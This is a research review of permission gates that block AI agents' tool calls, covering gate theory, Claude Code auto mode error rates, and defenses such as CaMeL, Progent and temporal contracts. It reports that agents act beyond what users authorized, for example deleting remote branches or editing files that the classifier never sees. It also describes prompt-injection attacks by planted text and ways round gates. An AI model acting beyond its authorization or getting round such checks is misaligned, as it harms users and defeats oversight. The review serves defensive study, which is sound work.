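Gu and Zhu prove that a simple test picks out the least intrusive rule. Let J be the lowest expected number of calls that the agent still needs to finish from a given state. Refusing an action costs one call and leaves the agent where it is, while allowing it costs one call and moves the agent on. The gate should therefore allow a safe action only if

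J(state after the action) ≤ J(current state)

In the example, J is 10 in the room and 1.25 at the start, so the gate should refuse entry. If only refusals count, the gate should allow an action unless J would rise by more than 1. J and the rule depend on each other, so a computer starts with the maximally permissive rule, calculates J, applies the test, and repeats until nothing changes.

Gu and Zhu apply this to their software-release agent, which must run tests and a security scan, in either order, before it asks for approval. Suppose once the tests have run, the agent keeps asking to deploy before it has done the scan. If it does so on more than 43/60 of its calls (about 72%), the least intrusive rule makes it do the scan before the tests, so it is never left with only the scan to do. The table gives the average number of extra refusals that premature requests cause.

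| Premature requests | Maximally permissive rule | Least intrusive rule |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of calls, after the tests only | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| 98% of calls, after the tests only | 24.4 | 1.2 |
| 90% of calls, after either check | 8.8 | 8.8 |

In the last row no order of checks avoids the problem, so the two rules are the same.

The test requires an estimate of how often the agent will propose each action. A bad estimate can't make the gate unsafe, because the test only removes actions that the maximally permissive rule allows, but it can make the gate very disruptive. In one of Gu and Zhu's cases, the agent proposes entering the room 99% of the time and the forbidden step 1% of the time, but the developer has estimated 50% and 99%. The gate blocks entry, so the task takes 100 calls on average instead of the 2 it would take under the permissive rule.

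The theory also assumes that a refusal doesn't change what the agent is likely to propose next. Gu and Zhu acknowledge that a real agent might adapt, repeat itself or give up. How the agent reacts matters a great deal, even in the two-room example. The table compares their assumption with two extreme alternatives, using the original probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9.

| After a refusal, the agent | Maximally permissive rule | Stricter rule |
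|---|---|---|
| Proposes with the same probabilities as before | 3 calls | 1.25 calls |
| Never proposes the refused action again | 1.38 calls | 1.2 calls |
| Proposes the refused action forever | 18% of runs never finish | 20% of runs never finish |

The stricter rule loses nearly all of its advantage when the agent learns from one refusal, and the less strict rule has the advantage when the agent never learns. Gu and Zhu's result still proves that the least restrictive rule need not be the least disruptive. Finding the least disruptive rule for a particular agent requires measuring how that agent responds to refusals.

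### Why logs from an agent without a gate are not enough

Ray proves that logs of agents working freely cannot, in general, determine how much a proposed gate will reduce useful performance. Most companies have such logs, so a developer could run the gate over the logged actions and count how many it would have blocked, without building anything, but that count would not generally be enough to determine the loss.

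The proof describes two agents that behave identically when nothing blocks them, and a gate that detects their forbidden actions equally well. If the gate blocks the first forbidden action, one agent finishes safely and the other proposes a new forbidden action, so preventing all harm takes more intervention with the second agent. Logs recorded without any blocking are the same for both agents, so collecting more of them wouldn't help tell the agents apart.

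The error can be large. In a small example Ray works through, the gate scores an agent's proposal as high-risk 40% of the time and low-risk otherwise. High-risk proposals are forbidden 80% of the time and low-risk ones 20%. The run ends if the gate allows the proposal, but if the gate blocks it, the agent makes a second proposal, which is always scored as low-risk. If the blocked proposal was high-risk, however, the second is forbidden 60% of the time.

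Consider a gate that blocks only high-risk proposals. Judging by logs without a gate, it would let through only the forbidden actions with low scores:

0.6 × 0.2 = 12% of runs

In use, it would also let through the forbidden second attempts:

0.12 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 36% of runs

The true failure rate is three times the rate inferred from the logs. A gate that keeps a record of what it blocked does better because it can be stricter with a retry after a high-risk proposal. If forbidden actions may get through in at most 5% of runs, the best gate with such a record blocks 0.55 harmless proposals per run, compared with 0.86 for the best gate that uses only the current score and step.

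Ray also reran a real agent with and without gates. The agent was a small model with 7 billion weights. It worked on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as banking and travel booking that contain planted text meant to hijack the agent. Two other small models served as gates, and each condition had 949 episodes.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
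| None | – | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Model with 3 billion weights | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |
| Model with 7 billion weights | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |

The smaller gate stopped nearly all the attacks by blocking almost four calls in five, but the agent's task success fell by only 7.4 points, a relative loss of less than a third. The share of blocked calls is a poor measure of lost work, partly because an agent that keeps retrying a blocked call raises the share without losing more work. The larger gate reduced task success by about one point, but its effect on attacks was not statistically significant.

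In a separate experiment, Ray ran 389 tasks with and without each gate and compared the results task by task. With the smaller gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was off, and 5 succeeded only when it was on. With the larger gate, the numbers were 29 and 22, so the outcome changed on 51 tasks even though the total number of successful attacks fell by only seven. Ray concludes that blocking an action changes what the agent does next, occasionally in the attacker's favor. That is the natural explanation, but some of the changes could also come from randomness in the agent's choices. Running the tasks a second time without a gate would show how many outcomes change by chance.

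### Auto mode in Claude Code

Anthropic introduced auto mode, its gate on Claude Code's actions, in March 2026. Many actions skip its classifier, including reading files and searching code, which change nothing, and editing files inside the project folder, which the user can undo with version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions, so neither those explanations nor text planted on a web page can lead it to approve an action. A fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks the actions it flags. Anthropic tested both stages on real actions and on 1,000 invented attempts to leak data. In the table, "overeager" actions are real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized.

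| | Ordinary actions falsely blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the user as having consented to it. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

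After a denial, the agent receives a message with the reason and an instruction to find a safer path without trying to get around the block. This breaks the assumption in Gu and Zhu's theory, because the message is meant to change what the agent proposes next. If the classifier denies three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands the decision to the user, or ends the process if it is running unattended.

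Long tasks need a way to continue after a false block. At a 0.4% false-block rate with independent errors, a task with 200 harmless actions has a 55% chance (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰) of at least one false block. But the expected number is only 0.8, so if each false block leads to a single retry, the gate adds less than one extra proposal to the task on average. The first stage alone would add an average of 17.

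False blocks probably aren't independent, however, because an agent's second attempt often resembles its first. If they were independent, three false blocks in a row would interrupt about one in 78,000 tasks of this length. But if each of the next two attempts after a false block had a 50% chance of being falsely blocked too, the chance that a harmless action leads to an interruption would be 0.004 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.001, and about 18% of tasks would be interrupted. The 0.4% false-block rate alone therefore doesn't determine how often tasks are interrupted. Anthropic says the agent usually finds another path after a false block, but it doesn't give the rate at which second attempts fail.

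Figures from customers don't settle this either. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a denial. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. That could be right, but a false-block rate of 0.4% would also produce a denial in 10% of sessions if a typical session sent the classifier 26 harmless actions and no dangerous ones.

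### Asking a person instead

Before auto mode, Claude Code asked the user to approve each command. This forbids nothing in advance, but it is very disruptive because a person has to stop and read even the harmless requests. Gu and Zhu's cost measure doesn't capture this disruption because it counts at most one model call for each allowed action.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of these prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do read some requests carefully. Many also avoid the prompts. By June, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule to approve some shell commands automatically. Most of those rules were broad enough to let through almost anything, for example by approving every Python command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned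 off.

The realistic alternative to auto mode is often a distracted reviewer or no reviewer. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 800 planted dangerous commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users choose the mode. An engineer at Gusto told Anthropic that he switches to checking each action himself when he works on live infrastructure, where mistakes do more damage. If many people do that, serious accidents will be more common in manual sessions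 even if manual review works well.

The evidence on completed work has a similar weakness. On Team and Enterprise plans, people who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. Fewer interruptions could plausibly explain the difference, but the busiest programmers also have the most reason to turn auto mode on. Randomly assigning users to a mode would separate the two explanations, and Anthropic could have done this when it began making auto mode the default in August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan now start in auto mode.

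### Ambiguous requests and hidden effects

Independent researchers have found much higher error rates on harder tasks. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The user's aim is always clear, but the wording may not make clear which items the user means. For example, "My stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention" covers one job in a list that also contains a colleague's job with a nearly identical name. For every request, the researchers decided in advance which items the agent was allowed to touch.

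Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran in isolated environments with imitation command-line tools, and another model judged each of the 253 actions that changed something. A person checked 50 of these judgments and agreed with 44.

| Actions | Forbidden: blocked | Forbidden: allowed | Permitted: blocked | Permitted: allowed | Misses | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to the classifier | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
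| File edits that skipped it | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 | 100% | 0% |
| All | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

Ji and colleagues stress that these rates don't contradict Anthropic's 17% and 0.4%, because the tasks are very different. Most of what programmers ask for is easy to judge, but AmPermBench is designed to place permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Telling them apart often requires knowing who owns a job or a file. The agent learns this from the results of its earlier actions, which the classifier doesn't receive. Over half of the actions in the test were forbidden, while the share in ordinary use must be tiny.

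The results still matter for real use. Anthropic's examples of what auto mode should block include an agent that deletes remote branches after a request to "clean up old branches", and one that guesses which job a user wants to cancel. On AmPermBench's branch requests, auto mode failed to block 17 of 22 forbidden actions. Since the test in April, however, Anthropic has given the classifier more information, including the state of the code repository before a destructive command.

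The file edits are a separate weakness. The imitation environments kept their records in ordinary files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the command for deleting a stored file, it often edited the record directly, and the classifier never saw the change. Ji and colleagues found no sign that the agent was trying to evade the gate. But if an agent edits files when it can't find a command, it might also do so when a command is blocked, so a stricter rule for shell commands could lead to more unchecked file edits.

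Despite these errors, the agent did slightly better with auto mode than without any permission checks, safely completing 42 of the 128 tasks compared with 38. The four-task difference could easily be chance, since the team ran each task only once. The classifier made most of its false blocks on requests to restart services, where it stopped 13 of 40 permitted actions. But the agent also improved most on these tasks, safely completing 19 of 32, up from 14 without checks. The classifier stopped restarts that would have spoiled the task, and when it wrongly blocked a permitted restart, the agent often tried again. These retries also inflated the number of false blocks.

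*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a different difficulty, harmless-looking commands that run a program that secretly deletes or overwrites the user's files. Each of the 102 dangerous tasks has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless program. Auto mode falsely blocked 3.9% of the safe twins, about ten times Anthropic's figure for ordinary work, and 62.7% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. The experiment used an OpenAI model in place of Anthropic's classifier model and an open Chinese model as the agent, so these numbers don't measure the version of auto mode that customers use.

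Their comparison of two gates is more reliable because it keeps the agent, the judging model and Claude Code the same. The alternative gate, Caper, runs each command in a copy of the working environment with no internet access, then gives the judging model a short report of what changed. If the judging model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason.

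| Gate in Claude Code | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Dangerous tasks completed safely | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 6.9% | 40.2% | 2.0% |

Caper stopped far more harmful commands, and the agent completed five times as many of the dangerous tasks safely. In one case, which used a version of Caper outside Claude Code, the user asked the agent to deploy a project with a tool that would also have overwritten a source file. Caper blocked the command and named the file. The agent then read the deployment script and copied the files itself. A block can therefore help an agent finish a task if it comes with a reason the agent can use.

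The gain was much smaller on SABER, a broader set of 682 programming tasks. Caper reduced harm from 14.8% to 10.0%, but safe completions rose only from 44.0% to 45.5%. Many of SABER's requests are themselves dangerous, so there may be no safer way to carry them out.

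## Whether forbidden actions can be specified precisely enough

Proofs about gates start from a list of forbidden actions. For the software-release agent the list was short, since the only thing it must never do was publish during a freeze. An agent that writes emails and moves money can do harm in ways that are much harder to list. Ray works with an assistant of this kind, which has one tool for sending email and another for transferring money, and gives it three rules:

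- Never transfer more than a fixed total to any one recipient in a day.
- Send nothing after the user withdraws permission.
- Never email private personal data to anyone outside an approved list.

A few lines of code can check the first two. The third depends on what the email means, so a person or a model has to read and judge it.

### Rules that code can check

The gate enforces the spending cap by keeping a daily running total for each recipient. If the cap is $500 and the assistant has sent someone $450 today, the gate allows a transfer of $40 and blocks one of $80. It needs only a yes-or-no flag for the withdrawn permission. The gate must have a reliable clock and an accurate record of past transfers, but enforcing these rules requires no interpretation. Ray's theorem on enforceable rules implies that such a gate can be sound and transparent.

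Transparency is relative to the written rule. If the rule forbids transfers above $500, a gate that enforces it perfectly will still stop a user from paying $600 in rent. It will also let an assistant send $500 to each of ten accounts, which might empty the user's savings. Exact checking removes mistakes in applying a rule but not in choosing it, so a gate can reduce useful work even if it never blocks an action the rule allows.

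Developers would also like to test a rule before they rely on it. The most basic test is whether the rule can ever block an action, since a mistake in writing it may mean that it never does. Ray proves that for some rule languages this question is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly for every rule. Two counters are enough to make it undecidable if they can go up and down and a rule can test whether they are at zero. Such counters can imitate any computer program, so someone could write a rule that forbids an action only if a given program eventually stops. To find out whether that rule can ever block anything, developers would have to find out whether the program ever stops, which is impossible in general. The gate can still enforce such a rule, since it only has to update the counters after each action and check the result.

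Spending caps avoid this because the totals only go up. With a cap of $500 in whole dollars, every total above 500 has the same effect, so an analysis has to consider only 502 cases (0 to 500, and "over"). It can also consider just one recipient, because the totals are separate and the rule treats all recipients alike. If the assistant can break the cap at all, it can do so with a single recipient. For a daily limit, the gate can start a new counter each day instead of resetting the old one, so no total ever goes down.

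Ray's analyzable language can express caps, quotas, bans after permission is withdrawn, and requirements to log in before access. Its rules can't compare one counter with another, so it can't express "never refund a customer more than they have paid". The number of approval tickets in Gu and Zhu's release agent can fall as well as rise, but they can still analyze the agent because they assume a limit on how many tickets can exist. Many ordinary business rules therefore fit within these limits, sometimes after a little rewriting.

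### Rules that need a judge

A judge that checks emails for private data will make mistakes, and a developer can only choose whether it misses more private data or flags more emails that contain none. Suppose the judge rates each email as low, medium or high risk, with these results:

| Rating | Emails with private data | Other emails | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 5% | 12 |
| Medium | 30% | 25% | 1.2 |
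| Low | 10% | 70% | 0.14 |

A rating's likelihood ratio is the share of forbidden emails that get that rating divided by the share of permitted emails that do. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the gate should first block emails whose ratings have the highest ratios, because this gives the lowest rate of false blocks for any miss rate the developer will accept.

| What the gate blocks | Misses | False blocks |
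|---|---|---|
| High | 40% | 5% |
| High and medium | 10% | 30% |
| High, medium and a random half of low | 5% | 65% |
| Everything | 0% | 100% |

These points lie on a curve that marks the fewest false blocks possible at each miss rate using the same ratings. The curve gets steeper at low miss rates, which matter most for safety. Cutting misses from 10% to 5% more than doubles the false blocks.

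Only better information moves the curve. Suppose the gate can also detect which emails draw on the customer database, and that all the low-rated emails with private data do so, but only a tenth of the other low-rated ones. The gate can then block all high- and medium-rated emails, plus the low-rated ones that draw on the database. It catches every email with private data and wrongly blocks 30% + 7% = 37% of the others, instead of 100%.

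Ray tested how much it helps a judge to know who gave an instruction. The experiment uses 123 pairs of tool calls from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether planted text can hijack an agent. The call and the instruction are identical within each pair, but in one version the instruction came from the user and in the other it came from text that a tool returned. A judge that sees only the call can do no better than chance. Given the source as well, a model with 7 billion weights rated the unauthorized version as riskier in 96.7% of pairs, counting ties as half. Smaller models gained little or nothing from the source, with a 3-billion-weight model scoring 56.1% and a half-billion-weight model exactly 50%. Even a judge that knows who gave an instruction can misjudge what that person agreed to, as auto mode's classifier often did.

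### A test of 23 judges

Ray also had 23 models rate the risk of 132 AgentDojo instructions on a scale from 0 to 100. The instructions were 97 tasks that a user might set and 35 goals that an attacker might plant. A standard measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen forbidden item is rated higher than a randomly chosen permitted one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.660 and 0.858 on this measure, and bigger models weren't reliably better.

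The next step was to turn each judge into a gate with a guaranteed miss rate. The method, called conformal calibration, takes the scores of n known violations and sets the threshold at the k-th lowest. If a new violation comes from the same source as the old ones, it is equally likely to land in any position among them, so

chance of a miss ≤ k / (n + 1)

With a target of 5%, all 23 judges had to block every action, mostly because the test was small. Each calibration used half of the 35 violations, so n was 17 or 18. Even with n = 18, a threshold at the lowest known score (k = 1) guarantees only 1/19, or about 5.3%, and the only stricter option is to block all actions. A 19th violation in the calibration set would have been enough to get a threshold, since 1/20 is exactly 5%.

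The result at a looser target of 10% is more informative about the judges. At that target, the gate blocks everything that scores at least as high as the least suspicious known violation. With Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model that Ray used as the reference, the gate missed 1% of the forbidden instructions and blocked 78% of the permitted ones, so the judge scored most permitted instructions at least as high as that violation. (The smaller gate in the live AgentDojo runs also blocked 78%, but of all calls.)

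However, the figure is weak evidence about deployed gates, because the test items were bare instruction strings rather than full tool calls with their history. Some of the attackers' goals read like ordinary requests, with nothing in the text to show that an attacker wrote them. On a separate set of 60 labeled actions written out as tool calls, a 7-billion-parameter judge with the same 10% target missed 6.4% of violations and falsely blocked only 3% of permitted actions. That set was small and probably easier. Together, the two tests suggest that the false-block rate depends heavily on how much relevant context the judge receives.

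The guarantee is harder to get for long tasks. To keep the chance of any miss in a 20-step task below 5%, the simplest version of the method allows 0.25% per step, and setting a threshold at that level requires at least 399 known violations. Calibrating on whole tasks instead of single steps removes the factor of 20, if the developer has enough complete tasks that went wrong. Ray found that many judges also miss more violations when someone manipulates the text they read, so the guarantee from a threshold set on ordinary data does not hold against an attacker.

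### Exact rules in place of a judgment

A developer might try to avoid using the judge by writing "contains private data" as an exact rule. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested several attempts at this with a coding agent that works on small projects. In one task, the agent has to upload a status report to an approved service, while planted text contains an instruction to send a file of secrets to the same service. A rule that checks only the destination allows both uploads.

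Cutting off the agent's network access stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in one set of tasks and 12 of 24 in a larger one. Singh and Srinivasa then restored uploads but blocked any that contained a complete line from the secrets file. All the harmless work went through, but two attacks in the larger set got past the rule by sending the secret's value without the rest of its line. In a further test, a stricter rule allowed only uploads that exactly matched an approved text. It stopped both attacks but also rejected both harmless reports, which differed from the approved text only in formatting. When the rule was changed to ignore formatting, the harmless reports got through and the attacks still failed.

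These experiments were very small (the last two had 12 and 4 runs) and used a single model, but they show how a precise rule that replaces a vague one can both allow forbidden actions and block permitted ones. They also show that carefully revising the rule can help. The final version worked because someone knew in advance what the report should contain. That check isn't available for an assistant that writes new emails, because there is no approved text to compare them with.

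### Limiting what the agent can do

Several designs try to remove the need to judge content by restricting where instructions can come from, which tools the agent can call, or the order in which it can call them.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a planner to turn the user's request into a program of tool calls that untrusted text can't change. Each value the program handles also carries a label that limits what the agent may do with it. If the user asks the assistant to send Dana the figures from a report, the report can supply the figures but can't add a step or change the recipient. Singh and Srinivasa report that CaMeL completes 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

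Other teams have found much larger losses with this kind of design. *AgentSys* (2026), a paper on a competing defense, reports that CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 30% of harmless tasks, about half as many as a lighter defense in the same comparison. *SPA* (2026) describes an agent that also plans first and then controls which information may flow into which call. Adding the flow control cut the attack success rate from 0.4% to zero, but it also cut the share of AgentDojo tasks completed by nearly half, from 53% to 29%.

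One likely reason is that many tasks can't be planned without reading something first. If the user says "do what my landlord's email asks", the plan has to come from the email, which the design forbids. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of defenses, concludes that most of them can't support such tasks. The size of the loss depends on how many of these tasks a benchmark contains, and presumably on how well the model plans.

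Flow control doesn't always reduce performance. In *Environment Steering* (2026), average task success on AgentDojo rose by 12.7% when a gate enforced rules about where data may go, and attacks succeeded less often. But for Kimi K2.5, a strong model with little room to improve, overly strict rules blocked some safe actions. The system also still needed a language model to judge the cases that are hardest to specify, which patterns can't easily express, such as whether code contains a secret key.

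*Progent* (2025) describes a gate that blocks any tool call not permitted by a list of rules. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, such as "send email only to this address". Since the right permissions depend on the task, a language model writes the rules and revises them as the agent learns more. A solver checks each revision, so the list of permitted calls can shrink automatically but can't grow without approval. Singh and Srinivasa report that with Progent, task success without attacks fell from 79.4% to 76.3%, and the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. Under attack, the protected agent completed 61.3% of its tasks, compared with 54.0% for the unprotected one.

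The gate applies these rules exactly, but a fallible model decided what they permit. The model now makes that judgment when it writes the rules instead of at each call. This is still an improvement if it writes the first rules before it reads any untrusted text. A person can also inspect a short list of rules more easily than a stream of calls.

Rules about types of action also can't distinguish an attack from the user's task when both use the same type of action. If the user wants to change a scheduled payment and the attacker wants to change it differently, permission to change payments covers both. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports that such rules lowered task success by 8.6 points, and that in 78% of the cases they still failed to handle, the attack used the same type of action as the user's task.

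### Hiding dangerous tools

In June 2026, Iyer and Babu, in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, proposed to hide dangerous tools until the agent needs them. An agent that has only to summarize an email never sees the tool that deletes it, so planted text can't persuade the agent to use it. Each tool comes with a description of what it needs, what it produces, how risky it is, and which facts must hold before the agent may see it. The system searches for the cheapest route to the goal and reveals only the tools for the next step:

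cost of a route = number of steps + λ × total risk

Here a read-only tool has a risk of 0, a reversible change has a risk of 1, and an irreversible change has a risk of 4. The developer sets λ, the penalty for risk.

On 182 tasks with a simulated agent that obeys any planted instruction it can, task success was 100% both with every tool visible and with the gate at λ = 2. The gate cut the attack success rate from 100% to zero. Setting λ to 0.5 lowered task success to 89%, because a smaller penalty for risk can lead the system to choose a route that the agent isn't authorized to take. For example, a task might have a dangerous one-step shortcut and a safe route of four steps, and the system picks whichever has the lower score. At λ = 2 the shortcut scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, so the system picks the safe route, which scores 4. At λ = 0.5 the shortcut scores only 3, so the system plans to use it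 but keeps the tool hidden because nobody has authorized it, and the agent is stuck.

Iyer and Babu also tested seven commercial and open models, and all of them completed every task that needed authorization. Adding the authorization check to the filter increased token use by about 17%. But Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks, risk labels and attacks themselves, and they say the main gap is the lack of an independent benchmark.

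The guarantee also depends on the facts that unlock a tool. When planted text could forge those facts, a quarter of the attacks succeeded. Even genuine facts may not mean what their names suggest. In the benchmark, reading the email establishes "deletion approved", the fact that unlocks the deletion tool. The gate enforces this condition perfectly, but few users would accept reading an email as approval to delete.

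### Contracts about order and number

Some rules depend more on what has already happened in a task than on any single call. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, write these rules as contracts in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always", "next" and "until". A contract might bar the agent from issuing a refund until someone has approved it, and from ever refunding more than $42. A program compiles each contract into a small state machine that advances with every tool call. Before a call runs, the gate checks whether it would break a contract in a way no later action could fix. If so, the gate blocks the call and tells the agent which step is missing.

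Xiao and colleagues tested this on SOPBench, where customer-service agents have to follow written procedures in seven fields, including banking and healthcare. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Protection | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
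| Temporal contracts | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The contracts and the judge blocked the same share of forbidden tasks, but the contracts reduced useful work by 1 point and the judge by 67. The gap widened as procedures grew. On tasks with ten or more constraints, the agent completed 6% of permitted tasks under the judge and all of them under the contracts. A better judge would surely reduce useful work less, but there seems to be little reason to use a judge for a rule that code can check. Most of the contracts' small loss came from healthcare, where the agent didn't try again after a block, although it received an explanation and was allowed to retry.

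SOPBench is close to an ideal case because its procedures already spell out the conditions and thresholds. Even so, when Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded runs in which agents had broken a procedure, the contracts caught only 75.1%. Giving the gate a perfect reading of the most important fact in each run raised this only to 75.4%, so they attributed the remaining quarter to missing rules.

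They also replayed AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o. Successful attacks fell from 47.7% to 11.1%, and completed tasks fell from 72.6% to 71.8%, a difference of one task. They counted any blocked run as a failure, which may slightly overstate the loss. A more serious problem is that they took the legitimate recipients and targets partly from each task's reference solution. A gate in real use would have no reference solution, so it would have to get them from the user or infer them from the request, and either could add false blocks.

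The main results for the four designs are as follows.

| Design | Test | Task success without | Task success with |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo | 84% | 77% |
| Progent | AgentDojo | 79.4% | 76.3% |
| Causal tool gating | Its developers' own benchmark | 100% | 100% |
| Temporal contracts | SOPBench | 91% | 90% |

The tests differ too much to rank the methods. Tool gating and temporal contracts lost almost no useful performance, but in both tests someone had already worked out which actions were permitted and when. The losses were larger on AgentDojo, where CaMeL and Progent had to derive the permissions from the user's request. This suggests that exact enforcement by itself reduces performance only slightly, and that most of the loss comes from not knowing exactly what the user would allow.

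### From a proof to a running system

Even a complete set of exact rules applies only to a model of the world, but the agent acts in the real world. Gu and Zhu set out four conditions under which their proof about the release process also holds for the running system, and give examples of how each can fail.

| Condition | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The model's starting state matches the real one. | The model starts with an approval that no person gave. |
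| Each real step changes the model in the matching way. | The software treats a call that deletes the live database as one that deletes the test copy. |
| Every state that the model allows is safe in reality. | The list of forbidden states leaves out leaked credentials. |
| Nothing bypasses the gate, and the model registers every outside event. | The agent calls the deployment service directly from a command line. |

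In the proof, the model and the real system match at the start, and they still match after each step because every step either goes through the gate or reaches the model as an event. The gate keeps the model out of forbidden states, so by the third condition the real system is safe too.

Some conditions are easier for a developer to meet than others. A sandbox can block access to the command line, and a trusted program can hold the passwords so that the agent can't use a service on its own. Without such measures, an agent can end up bypassing the gate, as with the file edits that auto mode's classifier never received. Gu and Zhu consider the most error-prone part to be the software that translates each proposed call into a step of the model. The first and third conditions depend on whether the person who wrote the model thought of everything that matters, which no proof can confirm.

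Gaps in the model can also stop useful work. If the gate described by Gu and Zhu receives an event that the model doesn't include, it halts all actions and calls a person, because it can no longer determine the system's state. That is sensible, but a developer who leaves out a common and harmless event will get frequent halts. Unreported events are worse for safety. If an incident should freeze releases but nobody reports it to the gate, the gate will keep approving releases.

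The guarantee also doesn't cover the content of each call. A permitted release can contain a hidden back door, a permitted message can carry a password, and a person can approve a malicious change without noticing. Gu and Zhu leave such cases to human reviewers, tests, and a separate validator that they don't analyze. For the email assistant, a proof could therefore cover the spending cap and the withdrawn permission, but the validator would still have to check for private data, with the error rates of whatever judge it uses.
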